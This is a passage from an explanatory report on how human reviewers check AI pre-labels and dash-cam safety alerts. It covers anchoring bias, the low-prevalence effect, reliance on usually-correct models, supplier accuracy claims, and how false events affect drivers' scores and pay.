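fits the answers well. P captures the ambiguity, and δ, which lies between 0 and 1, captures the pull. In their data, δ ranged from about 0.10 for small everyday photographs to 0.58 for plankton. They suggest that people accept less likely proposals when the image quality is poor.

Suppose δ is 0.2 for some set of road images. If 95% of people would call an object a car unaided, 96% will do so when the pre-label is "car", so the pre-label makes almost no difference. But if 40% of people would call a blurred cyclist a pedestrian unaided, 52% will do so when the pre-label is "pedestrian", and a majority vote would approve a label it would otherwise have rejected. The formula also implies that 20% of people would accept a label that nobody would choose unaided. That is hard to believe of a nearby car labelled "tram", so the formula probably shouldn't be applied to obvious mistakes.

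The ambiguous objects Penquitt and colleagues found include cars that might be vans, people who might be riders, and small or partly hidden objects. A detector is likely to be unsure about many of these objects, and a confidence threshold will send those to a reviewer. So even if pre-labels have little influence on people's answers across all road images, they may have more influence in the review queue.

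With enough answers about the same object, a developer can use the formula to estimate how many people would have accepted the label without seeing the model's answer. If 52% of people accept "pedestrian" and δ is 0.2, that share is (0.52 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 40%. In the experiment by Penquitt and colleagues, corrections of this kind removed only 57% of the bias for kitchen objects and 9% for Cityscapes. They also need several people's answers for every object, so a company that shows each label to a single reviewer can't use them.

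### Faster and more uniform video labels

A reviewer who labels an event in a video must also decide when it begins and ends. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) reports a pilot study of this task with 18 volunteers. The 30 clips came from a collection of surveillance-style footage that is often blurry and hard to interpret. The volunteers divided each clip into events, named each event and marked it as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five clips from scratch and five that already had a model's suggestions, and six people labelled each clip.

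Suggestions cut the average time per clip from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23%. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match. Suggestions raised agreement between pairs of volunteers from 0.62 to 0.67, but agreement with the combined answer of all six volunteers hardly changed, from 0.63 to 0.64.

People became more uniform mostly in how they timed events. The spread in when they thought an event ended shrank by 42%, while the variety of names they gave to events stayed almost the same. A shared suggestion may harmlessly remove a half-second difference over when a near-collision began, but a shared suggestion that the event is "normal" could hide a disagreement that matters.

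The volunteers left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged. They moved the boundaries of 65% and renamed or reclassified 50%, but never deleted one. They may have anchored on the model's list of events even though they edited most of the segments, or every suggestion may have covered something worth labelling.

The pilot can't show whether the model's suggestions made the labels better or worse, because it had no independent correct answers. The researchers compared the labels for each clip with a combined answer that included those same labels, some of which people had made with the model's help.

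### Why agreement between reviewers can mislead

Companies often have two people review the same label and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. This works only if the two could easily have disagreed. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 pre-labels wrong and both reviewers approve everything they see, they agree 100% of the time but all 50 errors remain.

Now suppose that two people label the same 1,000 objects without seeing the pre-labels, and each independently gets 10% wrong. They are both right about 810 objects and both wrong about 10. Even if they always make the same mistake on those 10, they agree on only 820 objects, or 82%. But about 99% of the labels they agree on are right, compared with 95% for the pair who agreed on everything. The developer also knows to check the 180 objects they disagree on. In practice, people make more of their mistakes on the same difficult objects, so the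 actual advantage would be smaller.

Beck and colleagues warn that many studies reporting high quality from pre-labels measured it by how much people agreed, which overstates quality if the same pre-labels influenced everyone. They also cite work on text labelling in which people who started from pre-labels made more systematic errors, while people working without them made more random ones. Averaging several people's answers removes random errors much better than shared ones.

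The agreement figures for the driving dataset *nuReasoning* compare the model's pre-labels with the reviewers' decisions before any correction. The dataset's documentation states that these figures measure neither the accuracy of the final labels nor independent agreement between people. Reviewers also removed cases that stayed ambiguous instead of forcing a label. This avoids false certainty, but it leaves fewer of the scenes where a pre-label would have influenced reviewers most.

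### What pre-labels save

Pre-labels can still be worth using. Besides the 23% saving in the video pilot, proposals roughly halved the time that class questions took in the relabelling by Penquitt and colleagues. Schmarje and colleagues cite a study of 54 people in which proposals improved both speed and accuracy. They also cite a study on texts about diagnostic reasoning that found benefits without noteworthy bias. Pre-labels also let people spend their time on what the model can't do. In the driving test by Gamboa and colleagues, the crowdworkers did best at night, when they found 65% of the cars that the detector had missed and raised the share of cars labelled from 32% to 76%. They improved on the detector, but no group started from unlabelled images, so the test can't show whether people did better with the detector's boxes than they would have without them.

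Showing reviewers the model's answer doesn't always save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), suggestions from language models didn't make people faster at subjective text labelling. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate each one, which may have used up any time they saved. For a quick question, reading and judging a suggestion may take as long as answering unaided.

*Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023) gives a rule for this trade-off. It recommends using proposals if some bias is tolerable. Otherwise, it recommends them only when they make labelling at least about three times as fast, because the time saved is then enough to collect the extra answers needed to correct the bias. Suggestions made people about 1.3 times as fast in the video pilot, and proposals made them about twice as fast in the relabelling project, so neither met that threshold. For clear road objects the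 bias may be small enough to tolerate, so a developer could reasonably use pre-labels for nearby cars and collect unaided answers for distant or half-hidden cyclists.

### When following the model is right

A reviewer who defers to the model isn't necessarily careless. Suppose the model's class labels are right 98% of the time, so the odds that any one is right are 49 to 1. A reviewer sees a blurred shape labelled "pedestrian" and thinks it looks four times more like a cyclist. If her impression is independent of the model's answer, she should divide the odds by four, which leaves them at about 12 to 1 in the model's favour. She should therefore approve the label unless she can get a better look.

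If a flag rule has picked out the doubtful cases and only half the labels in her queue are right, the odds start at 1 to 1, and the same impression makes it 4 to 1 that the model is wrong. So a reviewer needs to know how often the model is right in her own queue. If she relies on its overall accuracy, she could approve far too many labels.

If a company wants the best available label, it makes sense to combine the model's answer with the reviewer's. But if it wants to measure how often the model is wrong, a label made without seeing the model's answer is more useful, because reviewers who defer to the model make it look more accurate than it is.

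Reviewers who are asked to be more sceptical may overcorrect, changing labels that were right. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, one emissions table came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular accounting distinction, and only 21% of the workers accepted it. Reviewers can also add errors. On the rainy highway in the test by Gamboa and colleagues, a quarter of the boxes that crowdworkers added were wrong, mostly because they had marked trucks and construction vehicles as cars. The crowdworkers still found 61% of the cars the detector had missed, so its output became more complete but slightly less precise.

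Overcorrection can be added to the earlier formula for the errors that remain after review. Let s be the share of all outputs that reviewers see and o the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. The error rate after review is then

e(1 − rc) + o(s − er).

In the earlier example, reviewers corrected 9,600 of the 12,000 errors they saw. Suppose their queue held 100,000 outputs, 88,000 of them correct. If they wrongly changed 5% of the correct outputs, they would create 4,400 new errors, offsetting almost half of their corrections. The total number of errors after review would be 14,800 instead of 10,400. If they wrongly changed more than about 11%, there would be more errors after review than before.

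The limit gets tighter as errors become rarer. If reviewers instead checked a random selection in which 2% of the labels were wrong, and still caught 80% of the errors, they would do more harm than good once they changed more than about 1.6% of the correct labels. This calculation counts every error equally, which a developer may not want to do. If missing a pedestrian is much worse than calling a van a car, it may be worth accepting several needless corrections to catch one more missed pedestrian.

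## Why reviewers miss rare errors

Reviewers can miss errors even when no pre-label sways them, and they tend to miss a larger share when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of items in a reviewer's queue that contain what she is looking for, such as a wrong label or a real hazard. The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well people can tell targets from non-targets and how readily they report a target.

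### How much evidence a reviewer needs

Suppose a reviewer watches clips and decides whether each one shows a hazard. Signal detection theory represents her impression of the danger in each clip as a number. Her impressions of ordinary clips scatter around 0 in a bell curve, and her impressions of hazard clips scatter around a higher number. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"). At a d′ of 0, she is guessing. She reports a hazard when her impression exceeds a cutoff, called her criterion. If she raises it, she reports fewer ordinary clips by mistake but misses more hazards.

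The best criterion depends on the prevalence, p. To make as few errors as possible, she should report a hazard only when her impression is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a hazard clip as from an ordinary one. This likelihood ratio is 1 when half the clips show hazards and 24 when 4% do. If the two bell curves have the same width, the criterion that matches a given ratio is

d′/2 + ln(ratio)/d′.

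With a d′ of 2, the criterion is 1.00 when 50% of clips contain hazards and 2.59 when 4% do. The share of hazard clips that fall below the criterion, and are therefore missed, rises from 16% to 72%.

The criterion that minimises a reviewer's total errors also makes her miss 72% of hazards. Among 1,000 clips with 40 hazards, a reviewer who kept her criterion at 1.00 would miss about 6 hazards and wrongly report about 152 ordinary clips, for a total of about 158 errors. With a criterion of 2.59, she would miss about 29 hazards and wrongly report about 5 clips, for a total of about 34. If she reported nothing, she would make 40 errors and still be right 96% of the time, less than one percentage point below the best score she could get. So a company that grades reviewers on their percentage of correct answers gives them almost no reason to look for rare hazards.

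A missed hazard usually matters more than a false alarm. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) give a formula in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that weighs each outcome by its probability and its harm or benefit. If correct answers do no harm, the required likelihood ratio is (1 − p)/p times the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. The table shows the best a reviewer with a d′ of 2 can do.

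| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Required ratio | Hazards missed | Ordinary clips wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 4% | Equal | 24 | 72% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 10 times | 2.4 | 29% | 7.5% |
| 4% | 24 times | 1 | 16% | 16% |

People don't follow the formula exactly. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people moved their criterion too little when the rewards for the two answers differed, but came closer to the best criterion when prevalence changed. Telling reviewers that misses are serious may therefore help less than the table suggests, though it may still help somewhat, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect.

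### Rare hazards in dash-cam clips

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, looked for the effect in real dash-cam footage, running five online experiments with 96 licensed drivers aged 20 to 35. Each clip lasted 333 milliseconds, and hazard clips ended just as the filming driver began to react. Participants pressed one key if they saw something that would require a driver to respond, such as a braking car, a pedestrian or an animal, and another key if they didn't.

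In the first experiment, 16 people did the task on two days. One session had hazards in 220 of 440 clips (50%) and the other in 20 of 500 (4%). After every answer, they were shown whether they were right. They missed 18.2% of the hazards at 50% prevalence and 39.7% at 4%, while false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% of ordinary clips. Their d′ barely changed (2.31 and 2.53), so apparently they could tell hazards from ordinary scenes about equally well in both sessions but wanted more evidence before reporting one when hazards were rare.

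Judged by total errors, the participants did well. At their error rates, a session of 500 clips with 20 hazards produces about 8 misses and 7 false alarms. At the error rates from the 50% session, it would have produced about 4 misses and 41 false alarms. In theory, an observer with the same d′ would minimise total errors by reporting hazards even less often than the participants did, missing about half of them.

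The other experiments changed one condition at a time.

| Experiment | Prevalence compared | Missed when rarer | Missed when more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every answer | 4% and 50% | 39.7% | 18.2% |
| No feedback after answers | 4% and 50% | 26.6% | 23.6% |
| Feedback only after a miss | 4% and 50% | 25.6% | 16.1% |
| Chance to change each answer | 4% and 50% | 34.1% | 18.0% |
| Rarer hazards, with full feedback | 1% and 10% | 56.9% | 36.6% |

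Without feedback, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Most of the effect remained when people could change their answers, so they weren't just pressing the "no hazard" key out of habit. At 1% prevalence they missed more than half the hazards. Kosovicheva and colleagues had warned half the people in that experiment that observers often miss rare events and asked them to look carefully for the rare hazards, but this made no significant difference. The 1% session contained only five hazards, though, so each miss changed a person's miss rate by 20 percentage points, and with 16 people in each group, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

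People can miss even very dangerous road hazards more often when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, tested this by combining the same data with 48 other drivers' danger ratings of every clip. People missed fewer of the more dangerous hazards overall. But in the experiment with full feedback, the miss rate for the most dangerous quarter was still 12 percentage points higher at 4% prevalence than at 50%, and at least twice as high. For the least dangerous quarter, the gap was 32 points. When people could change their answers, the gap for the most dangerous quarter shrank to 6 points and was no longer statistically clear, so some of those misses were probably slips of the finger.

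### Why feedback can increase misses

The dash-cam experiments were small, but their results fit a much larger body of work. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical scans, simulated baggage and arrays of letters. Each comparison was between low prevalence (1–30%) and medium prevalence (40–60%). On average, people's criterion for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations more cautious at low prevalence. If criteria follow a bell curve, a typical person searching for rare targets is more cautious than about 96% of people searching for common ones. Sensitivity did not reliably change.

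The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Feedback after every answer was associated with a shift about 0.97 standard deviations larger than with no feedback, but the margin of error was wide (0.08 to 1.86). Summaries after a block of answers had no reliable effect, though all six estimates came from one publication. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect for workplaces that give little feedback.

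Telling people about their mistakes can make them miss more targets. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, suggest that this happens because people try to balance misses against false alarms. When targets are rare, most of the mistakes people hear about are false alarms (41 of the 45 in the calculation above), so they report fewer targets.

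Without feedback, people sometimes do the opposite and widen their definition of a rare target. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether coloured dots, ranging from blue to purple, were blue. As blue dots became rare, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. People also judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening when threatening faces became rare. People who keep answering "no" may start to suspect they are being too strict. The widening is weaker and less consistent when the right answer is clearer, and it reverses with feedback.

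A term like "distracted driving" also has unclear boundaries. If a fleet's drivers improved, a reviewer who got no feedback might begin to count a glance at the radio. Song and Wolfe looked for this kind of broadening in judgements of road hazards and found a small shift in the opposite direction, with people less willing to report a hazard when hazards were rare. Without feedback, a clip had to score 0.13 higher on a danger scale from 0 to 1 at low prevalence before people were as likely as not to report a hazard. With full feedback, it had to score 0.30 higher.

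Few paid reviewers get feedback on every decision. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which examines how security professionals check faces against identity documents, points out that a screener would be unnecessary if someone already knew the right answer. But a lack of feedback doesn't guarantee that a reviewer stays alert. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which simply telling people how common the targets were produced the prevalence effect, and a reviewer who knows that nearly all the labels are right has much the same information. Habits can also carry over. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, people who had judged skin lesions with rare targets and feedback stayed more cautious in the following block.

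### When the AI is usually right

Participants in the dash-cam experiments had no help from an AI. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) examined how such help affects decisions, using a simple letter search instead of road scenes. Each image contained ten letters on a cloudy background, and participants decided whether one of them was a perfect T among lopsided, L-like shapes. In four of the five experiments, a blue box marked the supposed T. Participants believed that a machine-learning model had placed the boxes, but the researchers had placed them to control exactly how often the "model" was wrong.

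The boxes helped overall. People judged 80% of the images correctly without boxes, 87% with boxes that were right only half the time, and 97% with boxes that were right 95% of the time.

The results were different for images where the model was wrong, either because it drew a box around an L when there was no T or because it left a T unmarked. The table shows how often people still gave the right answer on these images, which corresponds to the catch rate. The first two rows come from the second experiment, which also included images with both mistakes at once, and the rest come from the third.

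| Model's errors | Error caught | Model 70% right | 80% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix, highly rated workers | Wrong box | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Equal mix, highly rated workers | Unmarked T | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Only wrong boxes | Wrong box | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Only unmarked Ts | Unmarked T | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| Two-thirds wrong boxes, one-third unmarked Ts | Wrong box | 58% | 73% | 89% |
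| Two-thirds wrong boxes, one-third unmarked Ts | Unmarked T | 44% | 33% | 44% |

In the first four rows, people caught a smaller share of the errors at 90% accuracy than at 70%, but the evidence for a general decline is weaker than this suggests. Highly rated workers whose model was right 95% of the time caught significantly fewer wrong boxes than those whose model was right half the time. The declines in the third and fourth rows were not statistically significant, and the trend in the fifth row was upward. The last two experiments, which varied the instructions, also showed no consistent decline. At 90% accuracy, each person in the second experiment saw only four errors of each type, so the percentages are rough.

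Unmarked targets were much harder to catch than wrong boxes, consistent with the missing pedestrians in road images. People without any boxes found about 74% of the Ts. The highly rated workers, who had boxes, found fewer than 70% of the Ts that the model had missed, at every level of accuracy. They may have taken the lack of a box to mean there was nothing to find.

Matzen and colleagues think people caught fewer errors when the model was better because they came to rely on its boxes. Feedback can't explain the difference, since people got none on individual answers. Among those whose model was right half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 85% for people who estimated its accuracy correctly. The overestimates could also be a result of missing errors, since a person who notices few errors will naturally think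 the model is good.

People caught more errors when Matzen and colleagues asked them to watch for model errors in general than when they asked only for accurate answers. But warning people about one type of error did not make them better at catching it.

### Brief clips, novices and paid reviewers

Drivers in the hazard experiments saw each clip once, for a third of a second. Kosovicheva and colleagues kept the clips that short because longer ones would have given the hazard away by showing the car braking or swerving. A reviewer at a dash-cam company usually has several seconds of video, including the driver's reaction, and can replay it, which should raise her sensitivity (d′) considerably. With a d′ of 4 instead of 2, an observer who minimises total errors misses 2% of hazards when half the clips contain one, and 11% when only 4% do. So replay could prevent most misses and still leave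 reviewers several times as likely to miss a hazard when hazards are rare as when they are common.

Extra viewing time doesn't seem to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between searches with no time limit, those with 8 to 12 seconds and those with less than 6, although the tasks with tight deadlines may have had simpler images. Experienced people are affected too. Lyu and colleagues had 25 novices and 21 medical professionals judge whether blood cells were cancerous, with prevalence falling from 50% to 20%. The professionals were more accurate (80% compared with 68%) and their criterion shifted less, but it still became more cautious when they got feedback. Paid reviewers have more at stake than online volunteers, which could make them more careful. None of these experts reviewed driving video, so the size of the effect in professional dash-cam reviewers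 is unknown.

A reviewer with no time limit still has to decide when to stop looking. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory in which people have one threshold for calling something a target and another for giving up the search. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people found rare targets more slowly and missed more of them, but their false alarms didn't fall. Giving up too early would explain this result better than a higher threshold for calling something a target, which should also reduce false alarms. When a reviewer searches a street scene for an unlabelled cyclist, stopping early may matter as much as being too reluctant to report one.

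The evidence on how pace affects reviewers' errors is limited. In the third experiment by Matzen and colleagues, people who wrongly accepted a box had answered faster than those who rejected it, so hurrying may explain some of those errors. People who overlooked an unmarked T had spent about as long on the image as those who found it. A minimum viewing time might help more with wrong boxes than with missing ones, but the researchers didn't test this.

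There is even less evidence about fatigue. Psychologists have long studied how attention fades during monitoring, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that observers in earlier work on rare signals watched for brief ones, whereas a medical image stays on screen until the screener moves on. Labelled road images also stay on screen. The dash-cam sessions lasted about half an hour each, so they can't show what happens in the sixth hour of a shift.

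### As the model improves

When a company improves its labelling model but keeps sending reviewers the same number of labels, errors become rarer in the queue and reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. As an illustration, suppose reviewers missed wrong labels as often as drivers missed hazards in the 10% and 1% sessions, although a wrong label is a different kind of target. In a queue of 10,000 labels with 1,000 errors, they would catch 63% of the errors and approve the other 366. If a better model cut the errors in the queue to 100, they would catch 43% and approve 57.

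The better model still leaves far fewer errors. But a company that still assumed a catch rate of 63% would expect reviewers to approve 37 errors when they would actually approve 57. It therefore needs to measure the catch rate again whenever the model or the flag rule changes, since both changes alter how common errors are in the queue.

The company could try to keep prevalence up by sending reviewers only the most doubtful labels. If it cut the queue from 10,000 labels to 1,000, and those included 60 of the 100 errors, prevalence would rise from 1% to 6%. The other 40 errors would no longer reach reviewers, so even if the catch rate recovered fully to 63%, they would correct 38 errors, compared with 43 in the longer queue. Getting nearly the same result from a tenth of the work may well be worthwhile, but the company would have raised its catch rate by lowering its flag recall. Adding seeded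 errors would raise prevalence without removing any real errors from the queue. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

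## Human review of dash-cam events and driver risk scores

When a dash-cam supplier has people review only some events, the mistakes they miss affect individual drivers. At some fleets, a single false event can cost a driver part of her pay.

### From the camera to the manager's queue

Motive has people check only the events that its software scores with low confidence. Its dash cam looks for more than 20 kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as phone use or swerving, and alerts the driver immediately. A larger model in the cloud then analyses the video, sound and vehicle data and gives the event a confidence score. Events with a high score go straight to the fleet's manager. The others go to Motive's Safety Team of more than 400 people, who work around the clock and, the company says, remove false events within minutes. The manager can then coach the driver or dismiss the event.

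By Motive's count, more than 80% of events reach managers without human review. Fleets can also opt out of human review and rely on the cloud model alone. Motive promises that its team keeps drivers from being punished for false positives, but the team can only do that for the events it reviews.

Suppose the cameras record 10,000 events and the cloud model is confident about 8,000 of them. If it is right about 99% of those, 80 false events go to managers without review. If half of the other 2,000 are false and reviewers catch 80% of the false ones, they remove 800 and approve 200. Managers then receive 280 false events in total. Only the share of events the model is confident about (80%) comes from Motive; the other figures are invented.

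Samsara's optional review service skips phone-use events, so the fleet's manager has to catch any false ones. Under Samsara's rules, reviewers don't forward a following-distance event if another vehicle cut the driver off. They count a driver as inattentive if she looks away for at least 1.5 seconds of a 5-second video, or looks away three or more times.

Solera, another supplier, relies more heavily on people. According to Solera's *Fleet Safety*, its analysts spend six to eight weeks in a classroom, watch each video they receive from start to finish, and have their work reviewed several times for quality. LightMetrics instead uses a second AI model to re-examine every event the camera flags before a manager sees it, according to Automotive Fleet's *LightMetrics Launches Cloud AI Layer to Reduce False Driver Safety Alerts*.

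### What suppliers claim about accuracy

Motive advertises "up to 99% accuracy", and Netradyne's *Exclusively for Amazon DSPs* puts the accuracy of its alerts at about 99%. Both companies sell cameras, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many unsafe acts a camera missed. Motive gave the trade magazine FleetOwner more useful ranges, 88–99.5% of events detected and 0.5–12% false positives. At the low end of the detection range, the cameras miss 12% of events.

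LightMetrics reports that its second model, which filters drowsiness alerts, raised their precision from 94% to 99.1%. At 94% precision, 940 of 1,000 alerts would be real and 60 false. If the filter kept every real alert, it would have to cut the false ones to about 9 to reach 99.1%. A filter that removed half of the real alerts could reach the same precision by leaving 470 real alerts and 4 false ones. A fleet would need to know how many real alerts the filter removed to tell these two cases apart, and LightMetrics' precision figures don't show that.

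Customers' own reports are weak evidence too. Motive cites a 2026 white paper by the research firm IDC in which six organisations reported 50% higher AI accuracy from Motive than from other suppliers they had tried. Motive sponsored the paper, and all six organisations were its customers, so the sample excluded fleets that preferred a competitor.

### Unsafe driving that the camera misses

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute has tested dash cams by having a driver deliberately drive unsafely on a closed track. In one test, one driver performed six unsafe behaviours about 39 times each, by day, at twilight and at night, with cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx on the same windscreen (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023, *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing*). *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025) describes the institute's later, similar test of a Nauto camera. The table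 shows how often the Motive and Nauto systems produced no alert in the cab and no event on the fleet's dashboard.

| Staged behaviour | Motive: no alert or event | Nauto: no alert or event |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 5% | 0% |
| Texting with the phone held up | 8% | 0% |
| Texting with the phone in the lap | 48% | 0% |
| Following too closely | 0% | 50% |
| Rolling through a stop sign | 23% | 5% |
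| No seatbelt | 0% | 0% |

The two columns come from different years and different trucks, so they don't show which camera is better. Motive funded the first test, and the second test's sponsor chose its tasks. Each test used a single driver. The first didn't cover false alarms in depth, and the second measured only alerts and their timing. Neither covered what human reviewers did with the events.

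In the 2023 test, the Samsara and Lytx cameras missed far more than Motive's did, but that comparison is disputed. Samsara complained that the tested units had safety features disabled, and Virginia Tech learned after the study that Samsara's seatbelt alert had not been properly enabled. According to FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive’s marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* (2026), an arbitrator awarded Samsara $30.3 million in February 2026, partly because of how Motive had advertised this study and another one. A notice on Motive's product page, *AI Dashcam*, now states that an arbitrator ruled that the company's claims of being three to four times better than Samsara were "literally false". The misses by Motive's own camera are more believable, since Motive paid for the test and had no reason to want its own camera to do badly.

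When the camera misses a driver texting with the phone in her lap, there is no clip for anyone to review. Suppose drivers in the earlier example also did 3,000 unsafe things that the cameras didn't record. Perfect reviewers who checked all 10,000 recorded events would remove all 1,080 false ones, but they wouldn't find any of the 3,000 unrecorded ones. A reviewer can sometimes add a second behaviour that she notices in a clip, such as an unfastened seatbelt, but only if something else triggered the recording.

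Some alerts also reach the driver but not the dashboard. Motive's camera alerted the driver in every no-seatbelt trial, but in 82% of them nothing appeared on the dashboard. Camden and colleagues point out that each supplier has its own threshold for sending alerts to the dashboard.

Trying to reduce false alerts can increase misses. At the time of the 2023 test, Lytx had switched off its rolling-stop alert for all customers because it produced too many false alerts. As a result, no camera alert recorded the real violations either.

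### How one false event changes a driver's rank

Motive calculates its score from the last four weeks of driving and updates it every Monday. Its default weights for cameras that also film the driver include 10 for phone use, 9 for following too closely, 7 for a stop-sign violation, 5 for distraction and 4 for hard braking. Motive converts event rates into points with its own table, so the example below uses Motive's weights in a simpler, invented score:

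score = 100 − (sum of event weights) / (thousands of miles driven).

Five drivers work for the same fleet. One of them, Driver B, is wrongly flagged for following too closely because a car cut in front of her, and a reviewer approves the event.

| Driver | Miles in four weeks | Events correctly recorded | Score and rank before | Score and rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | One hard brake | 98.0 (1st) | 98.0 (1st) |
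| B | 1,000 | One hard brake | 96.0 (2nd) | 87.0 (5th) |
| C | 2,500 | Two stop-sign violations | 94.4 (3rd) | 94.4 (2nd) |
| D | 2,000 | Phone use, one hard brake | 93.0 (4th) | 93.0 (3rd) |
| E | 1,500 | Phone use, distraction | 90.0 (5th) | 90.0 (4th) |

One mistake moves driver B from second place to last, behind two colleagues who used their phones while driving. If the fleet requires a score of 90 for a bonus, she loses hers. With a four-week window and weekly updates, the false event could lower four of her scores in a row. The same mistake would have lowered driver A's score by only 4.5 points, because she drove twice as far, and she would have fallen to third.

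Suppose driver A texted twice with her phone in her lap and the camera missed it. Her score should be 88, which would have ranked her last before the false event lowered driver B's score, yet she stays first. A manager who looks into driver B's complaint can restore the 9 points driver B lost, but nobody has a reason to look into driver A's score.

Small differences in camera settings also affect scores. Motive warns that if a fleet makes the camera more sensitive, drivers will generate more events and their scores will fall. So a driver who scores 90 at one fleet may drive worse than one who scores 85 at another. Motive lets each fleet decide what score earns a bonus.

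### When a manager can see the driver's score

Samsara's review screen shows the driver's current score next to the video. Motive's performance list uses a red whistle to mark drivers who have had events that called for coaching, and the whistle may stay for the rest of the scoring period even after a manager has dismissed those events. A false event can therefore still affect how a manager sees a driver after it has stopped affecting her score.

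A manager who sees a low score may expect bad driving and find it in an ambiguous clip. This can be rational, as can deferring to a model that is usually right. But the manager's answer goes back into the score, so the driver's past counts twice. If an earlier false event lowered the score, the manager is more likely to confirm the next false event.

The effect could be large. Suppose two drivers each cover 2,000 miles and each have ten equally unclear clips of possible phone use. If the manager confirms seven for the driver with the low score and four for the other, the invented score above will put them 15 points further apart.

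A displayed severity rating could affect the decision in a different way. If a clip is labeled "severe", the manager may accept weaker evidence because missing a dangerous driver would be worse. That makes sense if the result is a short coaching talk, but less so if confirming the event also takes away a bonus, because a false alarm then harms the driver much more. A single confirmation is often used for both purposes, although taking away a bonus should require stronger evidence than coaching.

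No published experiment appears to have tested either effect on fleet managers. The experiments on pre-labels and hiring recommendations make it plausible that managers would be influenced, but they don't show by how much. A supplier could find out by showing managers the same clips with a high score, a low score or no score, assigned at random.

### Drivers who contested camera events

The best-known disputes involve Amazon, which began putting Netradyne cameras in its delivery vans in early 2021. For Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021), a reporter spoke to six drivers and to the owner of one of the small companies that employ drivers to deliver for Amazon. They described three different kinds of problem:

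- The camera recorded something that hadn't happened, such as a stop-sign violation on a dirt road with no stop sign.
- It measured correctly but missed the reason. When another car cut in, for example, the camera recorded the van as following too closely.
- It treated careful driving as a violation. Drivers got distraction events for checking their mirrors, and stop-sign events for stopping past the sign, where they could see around a bush.

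A reviewer watching the clip should catch most errors of the first kind. To catch the second kind, the reviewer also needs a rule that accounts for context, such as Samsara's rule about cut-ins. Catching the third kind may require overriding the company's definition of a violation, which reviewers usually have no power to do.

These events affected pay. Amazon gave each delivery company a weekly scorecard, and the owner said it paid 15 cents extra per package for the top rating, "fantastic". Companies with that rating typically had no more than five following-distance events per 100 trips. One company's owner told drivers that anyone with a single Netradyne event would lose their incentive.

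Accounts from six drivers and one owner can't show how often the cameras were wrong. Amazon told Vice that accidents had fallen by 48% since the cameras arrived, and stop-sign and signal violations by 77%. Fewer accidents would be a benefit, but Amazon gave no comparison with vans without cameras. The drop in violations is harder to interpret because the cameras count the violations. Several drivers said they had begun to stop twice at junctions, once for the camera and once to see the road, and others covered the cameras with stickers.

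Drivers and Amazon also disagreed about appeals. Amazon said its employees manually reviewed every appealed event, but four drivers and the company owner said appealing was impossible in most circumstances. Both accounts could be true, since the delivery company had to submit the appeal through a portal, and a driver in Oklahoma said his company wouldn't appeal without clear evidence. The owner called the process futile because there were so many events, each took work to review, and Amazon rarely overturned one.

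Suppliers have since made it easier to object. Netradyne introduced a feature that lets a driver dispute an alert in its app and notifies the fleet's safety manager. Lytx's *VEDR KI Disputes* sets out the process for companies that deliver for FedEx. These companies, not their drivers, have seven days after downloading an event to ask Lytx's own event review team to remove a behaviour from it. The team then decides whether to change Lytx's record.

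### What an appeal can reveal

An appeal can bring in facts that the clip doesn't show, such as a diversion or a medical reason for reaching into a bag. Appeals can also expose a pattern. If five drivers contest stop-sign events at the same junction, the problem is probably the sign or the stopping point the camera uses. But correcting the record may not prevent the next false event. Samsara tells customers that frequently dismissing events such as rolling stops doesn't immediately change how the camera behaves, though the company uses the feedback to improve its AI over time.

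A fleet can't work out its error rate from the number of successful appeals. Suppose its cameras record 10,000 events, 500 of them false. Drivers contest 60 of the false events and 20 real ones, and the fleet overturns 50, all of them false. The fleet could report that 62.5% of appeals succeeded or that it overturned 0.5% of events, but the actual error rate is 5%, and 450 false events remain.

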